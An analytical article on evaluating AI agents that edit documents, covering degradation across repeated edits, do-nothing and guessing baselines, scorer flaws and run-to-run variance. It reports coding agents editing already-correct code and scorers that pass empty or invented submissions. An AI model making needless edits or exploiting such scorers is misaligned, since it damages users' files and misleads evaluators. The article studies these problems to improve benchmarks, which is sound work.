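Part of the gap can come from averaging over easy and hard documents. Suppose half the documents always survive intact and the other half keep 93.6% of their content each time. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, it is (1 + 0.936¹⁰)/2, or about 76%, because the easy half still loses nothing.

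Repetition is another likely cause, since most environments have fewer than ten edits and the later round trips repeat earlier ones. In a separate test with one environment per domain, GPT 5.4 kept 66.9% when the edits varied. When it repeated a single edit and its inverse ten times, it kept 87.1% according to the paper's table, or 88.5% according to its text. New kinds of edit therefore seem to do more damage than repeats, but repeats still do some, as GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7% after 50 round trips.

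Most of the damage also occurs suddenly, which the averages don't show. Laban and colleagues count a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure, and these failures account for more than 80% of the loss for every model. Gemini had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of its chains, and by the tenth, 38.1% of its chains had had at least one. A user who checks the first few edits carefully and finds nothing wrong may therefore still end up with a badly damaged file.

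For the same reason, a single round trip is a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored within half a point of each other after the first round trip but were 16 points apart after the tenth. GPT 5 started with critical failures in fewer of its chains (14.9%, compared with 18.5% for Kimi K2.5) but had them in more by the end (71.5%, compared with 61.3%).

Longer documents degraded more. In a test on five domains, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000, though the gap was only 7 points after one round trip. Irrelevant files also lowered GPT 5.4's final score in the main experiment, which was 71.5% but would have been 77.8% without them.

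### Would proper editing tools prevent the damage?

A model without tools has to retype the whole document for every edit, and it could make an error in any line. An agent with an edit tool could change three lines of the data model and leave the other 37 untouched.

Laban and colleagues tested four GPT models with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four scored lower with the tools than without them, by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

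In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that these tools don't represent modern coding agents. The write tool replaces an entire file, so a model that uses it has to retype the whole document. Willison noted that a model could still replace short passages through Python. GPT 5.4 used only Python for 45% of its edits and wrote out the files itself for another 49%.

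The objection is fair, and the authors partly anticipated it in their paper, which says that the set-up is not an optimised, state-of-the-art agent. Their May 2026 follow-up, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but gives no measurements of such systems.

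Better tools would probably help with some edits more than others. A rename touches a few lines, but splitting a ledger into categories moves nearly all of them, and an edit tool offers little protection there. Splitting and merging were among the operations most associated with low scores in a test of GPT 5.2. Automated edits can also make unintended changes. Another participant in the Hacker News thread described a model that wrote a program to update the comment at the top of each source file, but the program also changed every line ending.

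The scores also date quickly. GPT 4o, from November 2024, ended at 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, ended at 71.5%. The figures are from early 2026 and don't cover the much stronger models released since.

### Checking that the edit survives

A round trip can also test the requested change itself if the evaluator inspects the file halfway through. In *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution*, Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti did this with class diagrams and database schemas that describe the same data. A class such as Product corresponds to a table, and its attributes to the table's columns.

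The researchers took ten matching pairs of diagram and schema and made ten kinds of change to each pair, editing both files by hand. They then gave a model the changed schema and one worked example of how a schema corresponds to a diagram. The model produced a class diagram from the schema, then a new schema from that diagram. The researchers compared both outputs with their own versions, checking whether each file loaded, how many lines were correct, and whether the change was present and consistently applied.

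A model that returns the input unchanged fails this test, because the output has to be in the other format. However, someone must again prepare reference files. The test also measures only whether the model can carry over an edit that a person has already made, not whether it can make the edit itself.

Each figure below is out of 100 cases.

| Model | Change correct in diagram | Change correct in final schema | Diagram loads | Final schema loads |
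|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 88 | 82 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75 | 70 | 88 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 74 | 68 | 88 | 65 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 55 | 46 | 71 | 70 |

The two checks measure different things. DeepSeek preserved the change more often than GPT-5 but produced fewer schemas that would load. Qwen's schemas loaded in 70 cases, but the change survived in only 46. A test that only opened the files would have missed one of Qwen's failures, in which it received a schema with the new class name, ElementNode, but used the old name, DataNode, in both its diagram and its final schema.

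The counts in Dao and colleagues' paper only partly support their conclusion that the models handle small, local edits reliably and struggle with restructuring. Across the four models, a class rename was still in the final schema in 35 of 40 cases, and an attribute deletion in 37. An attribute rename, the same kind of change as `code` to `sku`, was still there in only 20, fewer than the 33 for splitting a class in two, which is a major restructuring.

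The models often got the details of a split wrong even when the researchers counted the change as present. In the diagrams, all four models had a lower share of correct lines for splits than for any other change. Gemini, for example, split a class called Node into NodeMeta and NodeData but made one the parent of the other.

By inspecting the middle file, Dao and colleagues also found that the second translation sometimes repaired mistakes made in the first, although it more often carried them into a schema that looked valid. When DeepSeek handled split classes, 66% of the lines in its diagrams were correct on average, compared with 88% in its final schemas. The formats differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a plain round-trip test would have recorded only the better-looking final schema.

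The study's claims about consistency need more caution. Its abstract lists "run-to-run consistency over repeated executions" among the things measured, but ten pairs, ten changes, four models and two translations account for all 800 generated files, which leaves none from repeated runs. The researchers re-sent a prompt only if its output was invalid, and then only once.

Their measure of consistency is the standard deviation across the ten pairs. When GPT-5 produced diagrams with a renamed class, its shares of correct lines were 100, 61, 49, 100, 0, 93, 56, 100, 68 and 56%, a standard deviation of 30 points. Each result comes from a different file, so an agent with no randomness could show the same spread if some files were harder than others.

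Even on this measure, Gemini was less consistent than GPT-5, although the paper calls Gemini the most consistent model. Averaged over the ten changes, the standard deviation of the final schemas' scores was 36 points for Gemini and 33 for GPT-5. The scoring adds to the spread because a final schema that lacks the change counts as 0% correct.

### Longer tasks

DELEGATE-52 makes the work longer by adding more short edits. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) instead compared individual tasks of different lengths. They sorted 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing by how long a person would need to complete them. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two surrounding programs, producing 23,392 completed runs.

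With the simpler program, the average success rate of a single run fell as follows:

| Time a person would need | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

The other program let the model keep notes, which didn't improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores on the longer tasks.

The time a task takes a person predicted its difficulty for agents better in some domains than in others. Between the shortest and the longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

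They also argue that success falls faster than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failing. Under that independence assumption, a model with success rate p on short tasks would succeed on p⁴ of tasks four times as long. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33% on the tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and the observed rate was 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for instance, had a predicted rate of 74% and an observed rate of 85%. The factor of four is also a rough assumption, so these data don't establish that errors compound faster than independent ones would.

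As in DELEGATE-52, models that performed similarly on short tasks differed more on longer ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, while MiniMax M2.5 fell from 93.9% to 82.8%.

Success rates can fall on long tasks even if errors don't accumulate. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The long tasks may have been harder from the start, although Khanal and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that one error leads to another. Every run also had a fixed limit on steps and input text, which long tasks are more likely to reach. DELEGATE-52 gives more direct evidence of accumulation because it follows the same document from one edit to the next.

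## What doing nothing, guessing or a simple script would score

The rename changes only three of the data model's 40 lines, so an agent that did nothing would still match 92.5% of the target file. An evaluator needs to know what trivial behaviour would score on the same tasks, with the same checker, to interpret any accuracy figure.

### Rescaling a score against its baseline

A common correction moves the zero point to the baseline:

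rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The untouched file now scores 0, and a perfect file still scores 1. An agent that makes two of the three required changes and no other edit gets 39 of the 40 lines right, or 97.5%. Its rescaled score is (0.975 − 0.925) / (1 − 0.925), or 0.67, which is the share of the required changes it made.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) uses the same formula to measure how often models agree with their own earlier answers. Guessing produces 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question and 25% on a question with four options, so 75% agreement becomes 0.5 on the yes-or-no question and 0.67 on the four-option one.

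Rescaled scores don't distinguish omissions from damage. An agent that makes all three changes but spoils one other line gets 0.67, the same as an agent that makes only two of the changes and damages nothing. The scores also have no fixed lower limit. An agent that makes the three changes but reformats the other 37 lines matches only 3 of 40 lines and scores −11.3. Averaging that file with nine perfect ones gives −0.23, which looks worse than doing nothing, which scores 0. When the right response is to leave the file alone, the baseline is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

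Strict success needs no such correction on a task like the rename, because an untouched file fails. A baseline is still necessary when a checker has gaps or some tasks require no change.

### What an untouched building model could earn

*BIM-Edit* doesn't report a do-nothing score, but its scoring rules allow an estimate.

| Task | Geometry | Semantics | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 0 | 0 | 0 |
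| Update | Higher the closer the old shape is to the new one | 0.5 to 1 if the two shapes overlap enough, otherwise 0 | 1 if the target edit changes no relations, otherwise 0 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For creations and deletions, an untouched file has an empty list of changes, so nothing matches the target's edit. The rules don't specify how to score geometry when one side has no points, but 0 is the natural reading. For updates, the scorer compares the object's final state in both files, and the old object often resembles the new one.

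GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.70 after reducing the wall to a stub. In the untouched file, the wall is 4.45 m long and one face is 6.5 cm out of place. Leaving it alone would give a geometry score of about exp(−5 × 0.065 / 4.45), or 0.93, and at least 0.5 for semantics, because it is still a wall. If the target edit changes no relations, the untouched wall would also get 1 for topology, for an average of at least 0.81, which is higher than the model's score.

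The topology credit is the least certain part of this estimate. The rules also count "modified" objects as topology edits, but they don't define whether a new shape alone makes an object modified. In the misplaced-window example, the agent changed no relations but got 0 for topology. If a new shape counts, the lower bound for the untouched wall falls to 0.48.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.82 for lengthening another wall from 8.51 m to 10.85 m. The old wall covers 78% of the new one, so most sampled points have a close neighbour and the untouched wall's geometry score should be close to 1. It should also get full marks for semantics, because Sonnet got them after changing only the wall's shape data. It would get 0 for topology, because the target edit changes relations. Doing nothing would therefore score about 0.67, and rescaling Sonnet's 0.82 against that baseline gives 0.47.

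Leaving every file unchanged can't average more than 33 out of 100 across the benchmark, because it earns nothing on two thirds of the tasks. If it averaged 67 on the remaining third, the update tasks, the baseline would be 22. Rescaling scores so that this baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 100 would turn the published averages of 37.5 to 49.5 into 20 to 35.

Judging by the rebuilt scorer, the official scorer may treat deletions the wrong way round. If so, an untouched file would score 0.33 on every deletion, which would add 11 points to its average. Running the official scorer on untouched files would show whether this happens. That needs no model calls and takes less than two hours for all 324 tasks.

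### The do-nothing agent on τ-bench

An agent that does nothing passes 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of its retail tasks. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the checker also looks for required text in the agent's replies on some tasks, but tasks that call for a refusal often require none, so an agent that says nothing can pass them. An agent that outputs the entire database scores slightly higher, 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks, because its output contains any required text that comes from the data.

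Some real agents have scored lower on the airline tasks than the agent that does nothing, which gets 38%. An agent running GPT-4o got 35%. On Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, agents running GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, two models from early 2025, scored 16% and 10%. With 38% as the baseline, these last two scores rescale to −0.35 and −0.45.

A negative score doesn't mean that an agent achieved nothing, because it may have passed tasks that the do-nothing agent fails. Let b be the share of tasks that doing nothing passes, c the agent's success rate on those tasks, and a its success rate on the rest. Its overall success rate is

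s = (1 − b)a + bc.

The rescaled score equals a only when c is 1. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks that need action (a) and 40% of those that don't (c). With b at 38%, its overall rate is 52.4%, which rescales to 0.23. That figure makes the agent look poor at carrying out requests, although its main weakness is acting when it shouldn't. Reporting a and c separately avoids this confusion.

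The low leaderboard scores point to the same weakness. GPT-4.1 scored 16%, which is 8 tasks. If Princeton used the same tasks and scoring, GPT-4.1 failed at least 11 of the 19 tasks that an agent would pass by doing nothing. Unless the run breaks down, an agent can fail those tasks only by changing the database.

Several groups have since revised τ-bench, but their summaries don't mention a fix for this problem. *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-Bench Verified, which corrects annotation errors and clarifies policies. Sierra, which develops the benchmark, used *SABER*'s analysis to make more than 75 task fixes in a later version, τ³-bench. According to Sierra's project page, *τ-Bench*, the fixes removed incorrect expected actions and impossible constraints, clarified instructions and added missing fallback behaviour. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving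 out those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions or similar faults.

A refusal task with a correct answer key could remain after all of these revisions, and an agent that does nothing could still pass it. The do-nothing score on Princeton's 26 tasks could be anywhere from 0 to 73%, depending on how many of the 19 tasks are among them.

In a September 2026 audit, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues replayed recorded runs through τ-bench's official scorer. The scorer correctly rejected a run with a corrupted database entry and another with a wrong answer, but an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. Anyone who uses a version of τ-bench can measure its do-nothing score the same way, without calling a model.

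### Two kinds of guessing

An agent that beats the do-nothing baseline has improved the files more than it has damaged them, at least by the checker's measure. That doesn't show that it understood the requests, since some guesses beat the baseline too.

One guess is to make the most common edit every time. Suppose 100 requests each name a field and ask for a new type, and 55 of them ask for a whole number. A program that turns every named field into a whole number passes 55% of the tasks without reading which type the user wants. An agent has to beat that score to show that it responds to the requested change. A more even mix of edits lowers the score from this guess.

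The other way to guess is to pick a random element that the requested change could apply to and make the change there. If a storey has eight walls and the request is to delete the one opposite the entrance, a random choice succeeds one time in eight. Beating this baseline shows that the agent can find the right element.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator should calculate the chance that a random choice succeeds on each task, then average those chances. If half the tasks have 2 eligible elements and half have 20, the average is (1/2 + 1/20)/2, or 27.5%. Dividing 1 by the average number of eligible elements, 11, gives about 9%, which is much too low.

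Lucky guesses probably explain little of the scores in *BIM-Edit*. Most models scored about as well in the realistic buildings as in the small scenes, even though a random choice should succeed less often in the larger files. In addition, a third of the requests specify the element directly, so the model doesn't have to guess it.

Random choice can also serve as a baseline for timing. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) discusses an experiment that compared a monitor, which warned an agent about faults and told it how to recover, with a placebo that gave the same number of warnings at other points in the run. The difference was 0.88 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.39 to 6.14. This provides no evidence that the timing mattered, although the interval is too wide to rule out a benefit of several points. Without the placebo, the developers might have credited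 the monitor's timing with a gain that came from the recovery advice.

### Scripts, single answers and people

A hand-written script follows fixed rules and can't interpret an unfamiliar request. If it does as well as an agent, success on the benchmark is no evidence of the model's ability, and a user with the same job has good reason to use the script. For a fair comparison, the script's author shouldn't see the test answers.

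On the data-extraction benchmark ComtradeBench, a script nearly matched two leading models, partly because the surrounding program did the difficult work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found a second cause in the scorer, which checked the agent's log and the row count the agent reported but never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. An empty data file with a well-formed log and summary scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

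The researchers then tested seven models on one task, with five generated versions of the data, and changed the program and the scorer separately. With the original program, all seven models submitted identical records, so even a new scorer that checked the records gave them equal marks. With a program that left retries, duplicate removal and submission to the model, four models scored 1 under the new scorer, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0. The old scorer gave Llama 0.523 for the same submissions. One task is not enough to rank the models, but the experiment shows that the original tie came from the benchmark.

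A script can also show that an apparent weakness of the models has another cause. In a follow-up, the researchers cut an agent's request quota partway through some runs. Three models retrieved 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points less of the data than in runs under steady difficulty, and a script that always retried after an error retrieved 9.6 points less. The smaller quota alone could therefore explain the models' losses, even if they made no bad decisions.

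Another baseline is to ask the model once, without tools, and save its answer as the new file. If an agent beats this baseline, its tools and repeated steps add something. Tools don't always help, and scores on DELEGATE-52 were lower with them. The comparison is informative only if the model can write out the whole file, which is unrealistic for a building with hundreds of elements.

The score also depends on the program surrounding the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same 15 τ-bench retail tasks with each of the benchmark's four programs. The model passed 10 tasks with one program and 6 with another. They ran each combination only once, so some of this difference may be luck.

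A human expert's score provides a reference point near the top of the scale. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes an example report for BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, with scores of 92.96% for a database expert and 0% for doing nothing. The expert's score reflects one person working under particular conditions, so the report should also describe that person's experience, time limit and software.

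People's failures can also reveal faulty tasks. A check of 500 BIRD tasks found errors in 11.65% of the reference queries, so an expert may lose marks for correct answers. *BIM-Edit* reports no human scores. Asking engineers to attempt the tasks from the requests alone would show how much of the low solve rate comes from ambiguous requests or faulty scoring.

### When the right edit is no edit

Users sometimes request a change that someone has already made, or one that refers to a field that doesn't exist. If every test task needs an edit, an agent that always edits loses no points for it.

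Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested how coding agents behave when there is nothing to fix. For ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Mehta applied the known correct repair beforehand but still gave the agent the original bug report. The agent should have tried to reproduce the bug, found that it was gone and submitted nothing.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each attempted every task five times. Each model submitted edits to the already correct code on 60–90% of its runs. GPT-5 submitted an empty patch on 40% of its runs, while the other three rarely did. The remaining runs reached the step limit without a submission.

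The bug report may have encouraged these edits, since it describes a fault that no longer exists. Mehta also counted every non-empty patch as an error, so the figures don't show how many of the edits did harm. The study covers only ten tasks, one surrounding program and models that newer ones have since replaced. It still shows a tendency that the standard benchmark can't measure, because every task in that benchmark contains a real bug.

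For the data model, a no-change task could ask the agent to rename `code` to `sku` in a file where the field is already called `sku`. The preservation check would fail any edit, but an agent that crashed immediately would pass, as on τ-bench. The evaluator can prevent this by also requiring an answer that depends on reading the file, such as the number of the line that defines `sku`.

Another solution is to pair the task with the original file, in which the field does need renaming, and to count a success only if the agent handles both files correctly. An agent that always edits and one that never edits would then both score 0. An agent that chooses at random between doing nothing and making a perfect edit would pass a quarter of the pairs, so the baseline is 25%.

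## What one run per task can show

The simplest way to evaluate an agent is to run it once on every task and report the share of runs that pass. Some benchmarks still do only this. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, runs each of its 24 tasks once per condition, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

A single-run score is an unbiased estimate of m, the average success probability over the tasks. It can't show which successes would recur if the tasks were run again.

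### Why agents A and B look alike

Agent A always passes the same 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance of passing each task. If each agent runs once per task, A passes 50 tasks and B passes about 50, and neither list of results shows which agent produced it.

The reason is a simple identity. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let pᵢ be the success probability on task i. The results vary partly because repeated runs on the same task differ, and partly because some tasks are easier than others:

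within-task variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = m − average of pᵢ²

between-task variance = average of (pᵢ − m)² = average of pᵢ² − m²

The average of pᵢ² cancels when the two are added, so the total is always m − m², or m(1 − m).

| | Within-task variance | Between-task variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agent B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

One run per task gives an estimate of m and therefore of the total, but no information about how the total divides. Dividing it takes at least a second run on some of the tasks. (The between-task share of the total is the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between runs.)

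The total also determines the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the average being estimated. For N tasks drawn independently from a larger population, it is

√(m(1 − m) / N).

With one run on each of 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. For the 24 tasks of *AGIBenchmark*, the standard error at the same success rate would be about 10 points.

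That error describes how much the score would vary with a fresh set of tasks. If the evaluator reruns the same 100 tasks, only the within-task part matters. Agent A gets exactly 50% again, while agent B's score still has a standard error of 5 points.

### Passes that don't recur

A single pass is weak evidence about its own task. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only success probabilities below 5%.

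Across a benchmark, the chance that a pass would recur on a second run is the average of pᵢ², divided by m. This is 100% for agent A and 50% for agent B. Published results cover much of that range. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, ran the model Astra five times on each of 50 tasks. Astra got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks, a pattern very close to agent A's. When Sahoo and colleagues ran the coding model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases, 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results.

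Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. They also compared five models' recorded scores with their scores from repeated runs. On tasks with a recorded pass but inconsistent repeats, the repeats averaged 0.12 to 0.31 lower than the recorded score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeats of recorded failures tended to score higher, so the average over all tasks rose by no more than 0.03. One would expect this pattern when luck contributes to the recorded results, because lucky passes and unlucky failures roughly balance in the average, but a user who selects only the passes gets a disproportionate share of lucky results.

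A partial-credit score from a single run can also mislead. In one business-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs from the same starting state scored between 0.000 and 0.679. On an expense-reimbursement task, Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Its best score equalled that of Claude Opus, so a single run could have made the two models look equally good or very different.

An overall score varies less between runs than the individual results it combines, because independent variations partly cancel out. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), overall scores from separate repetitions had a correlation of at least 0.98, but only 79% of individual tests had the same verdict in all three repetitions. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, the standard deviation between rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points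 for an agent's overall score and averaged 6.9 to 13.2 points for its reward on a single task.

A total score can be steady across runs by coincidence. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 software tasks, giving partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest total, with a 95% run-to-run interval of ±0.4 points, but the least consistent results on individual tasks, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. The paper's explanation, that the variation averages out across tasks, can't account for so narrow an interval, because independent variation of that size on 100 tasks would give a five-run average an interval of at least ±1.5 points. The ±0.4 comes from only five totals, which were probably close together by luck.

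Results for individual tasks give a much better estimate of run-to-run variation than total scores do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs on 100 tasks with a 50% success probability. Estimates of the run-to-run variance based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates made task by task.

### How far a single-run score can move

Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 60,000 coding runs on SWE-bench Verified, using twelve configurations that combined three open-weight models, two surrounding programs and two temperature settings. They ran each configuration ten times on the whole benchmark, and the gap between its lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% with one of the programs. A developer who saw only those two scores might report a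 3.6-point improvement even though the configuration hadn't changed.

The range depends on the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better summary. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores, in per cent.

| Model and program | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
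| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation in any of the six pairs, but ten runs are too few to show that it increased the variation. Rounding and tool timing still vary from run to run at that setting.

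The setting delayed the split. With nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B, but nearly all the work still came after the split.

Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average by 11 points with one program and 15 with the other. An evaluator who chooses it for repeatability may therefore get a score that still varies and that understates how well the agent performs as people use it.

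A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 fixed tasks implies a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with R2E-Gym, for a total variance of 0.23, so by the identity, about half of its variance came from differences between runs on the same task. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent at the recommended temperature, the share was about a quarter. Both estimates are rough because each is based on ten totals.

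The three models are no longer current, but newer ones vary too. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) evaluated sixteen systems, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, on 555 tasks in which agents update customer records. Over three rounds, the standard deviations were 0.5 to 2.1 points. Gemini passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, even though fifteen tasks changed from pass to fail and another fifteen from fail to pass.

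### Comparing two agents on one run each

Suppose agents C and D attempt the same 100 tasks once each. C alone solves 12 of them, D alone solves 7, and both pass or both fail each of the other 81. C's score is five points higher, which many leaderboards would present as a clear lead.

The 81 shared verdicts don't favour either agent, so the evidence lies in the other 19. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to go to C as to D. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, is the same as for 19 tosses of a fair coin:

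2 × P(at least 12 heads in 19 tosses) = 2 × 94,184 / 524,288 ≈ 0.36.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Luck alone would produce a lead of five points or more in over a third of such comparisons, so the lead is poor evidence that C is better. With 19 differing verdicts, the split would have to be at least 15 to 4 for the p-value to fall below the usual 0.05.

The same calculation applies to the ranking in *BIM-Edit*, where Qwen 3.6 Plus fully solved 11 tasks and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 5. If Qwen's 11 include all of Gemini's 5, Qwen alone solved 6 tasks, Gemini alone solved none, and the p-value is 0.03. If the two sets don't overlap, the split is 11 to 5 and the p-value is 0.21. Readers can't tell which p-value is right when a benchmark publishes only totals.

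Luck can produce large leads when within-task variance is high. Two copies of agent A would always tie, but two copies of agent B, each run once on 100 tasks, would score five or more points apart about half the time.

But a high p-value doesn't show that two agents are equal. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 459. Gemini passed 50 tasks that Opus failed, and Opus passed 45 that Gemini failed, which gives a p-value of 0.68. Gemini also led in the next two rounds, by 18 and 15 tasks. The first round couldn't detect a difference of that size. It also didn't separate GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which each passed 451 tasks but averaged 82.8%, 81.7% and 80.3% over three rounds.

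Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs such comparisons need. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single-run score and Δ the true difference between two agents. To detect the difference 80% of the time at the 0.05 level, each agent needs about

2 × (2.8σ / Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark. At their median σ of 1.5 points, that is 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. With one run each, the difference has to be about 6 points. The formula treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it shows whether one agent is better on those tasks, and a broader claim needs a wider margin.

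### The case for single runs

Despite these problems, one run per task can be the best use of a limited budget. If an evaluator runs each of N tasks K times, the variance of the average score is

(between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / N.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives this formula for tasks drawn independently from one population. More runs per task reduce only the within-task part, while more tasks reduce both parts.

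Suppose the budget allows 500 runs, the between-task variance is 0.15, and the within-task variance is 0.10. Running 500 tasks once each gives a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. Running 100 tasks five times each gives √(0.17/100), or 4.1 points. For agent A, whose runs on a task never differ, the second plan would raise the standard error from 2.2 to 5 points, because repeats add no information. For agent B, whose tasks are all equally hard, both plans give the same standard error. Repeating tasks never gives a better estimate of the population average, as long as a new task uses no more of the budget than a repeat.

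The results from *ExpertCrowd-SWE* support this. The 95% intervals were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for variation from the choice of tasks and ±0.4 to ±1.9 for variation between runs. The run-to-run intervals are for five-run averages, so for a single run they would be √5 times as wide, or about ±0.9 to ±4.2. Even with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 3.6 points over GPT-6 Astra had an interval from −1.4 to 9.7.

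Repeated runs can also give false confidence if an evaluator counts them as extra tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

Cutting tasks to make room for repeat runs also has a drawback, because too few tasks may not reproduce the full benchmark's verdict on which of two agents is better. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how many tasks are enough. With up to a quarter of comparisons allowed to remain undecided, reproducing the verdict took 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. However, Huang treats the full benchmark's verdict as correct, even when it depends on a single task. Some of the tasks in the 90% may therefore be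 needed only to reproduce verdicts that were due to luck.

### Where that case breaks down

The argument assumes that new tasks are available and cheap. Structured files often need a hand-made target or specification, so one more task can cost far more than one more run. The best number of runs per task is then about

√((within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)).

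With the variances above and a task that costs as much as 20 runs, this comes to 3.7, so about four runs per task would give the most precise average.

New tasks also have to be independent. IfcEditBench has 1,990 tasks, but they come from 13 building projects and a limited set of templates. An agent that misreads one building may fail many of that building's tasks, so the 1,990 results contain less information than the formula assumes, and more runs per task wouldn't correct that either.

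The case for one run per task is even weaker when comparing agents. When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the variation in difficulty cancels because a hard task is usually hard for both, but the luck of individual runs doesn't cancel. Wang measured both kinds of variation for many pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation is typically larger in paired comparisons. With one answer per problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 8 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging over many answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

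For the same money, adding tasks would still be at least as good as adding runs, but the disadvantage of repeating tasks becomes small, and on a fixed benchmark repeated runs are the only way to gain precision. The pattern has exceptions. On CRUXEval, another coding test, most of the variation came from differences between tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and from differences between runs at 0.8. Most of these measurements come from single answers rather than from agents working over many steps.

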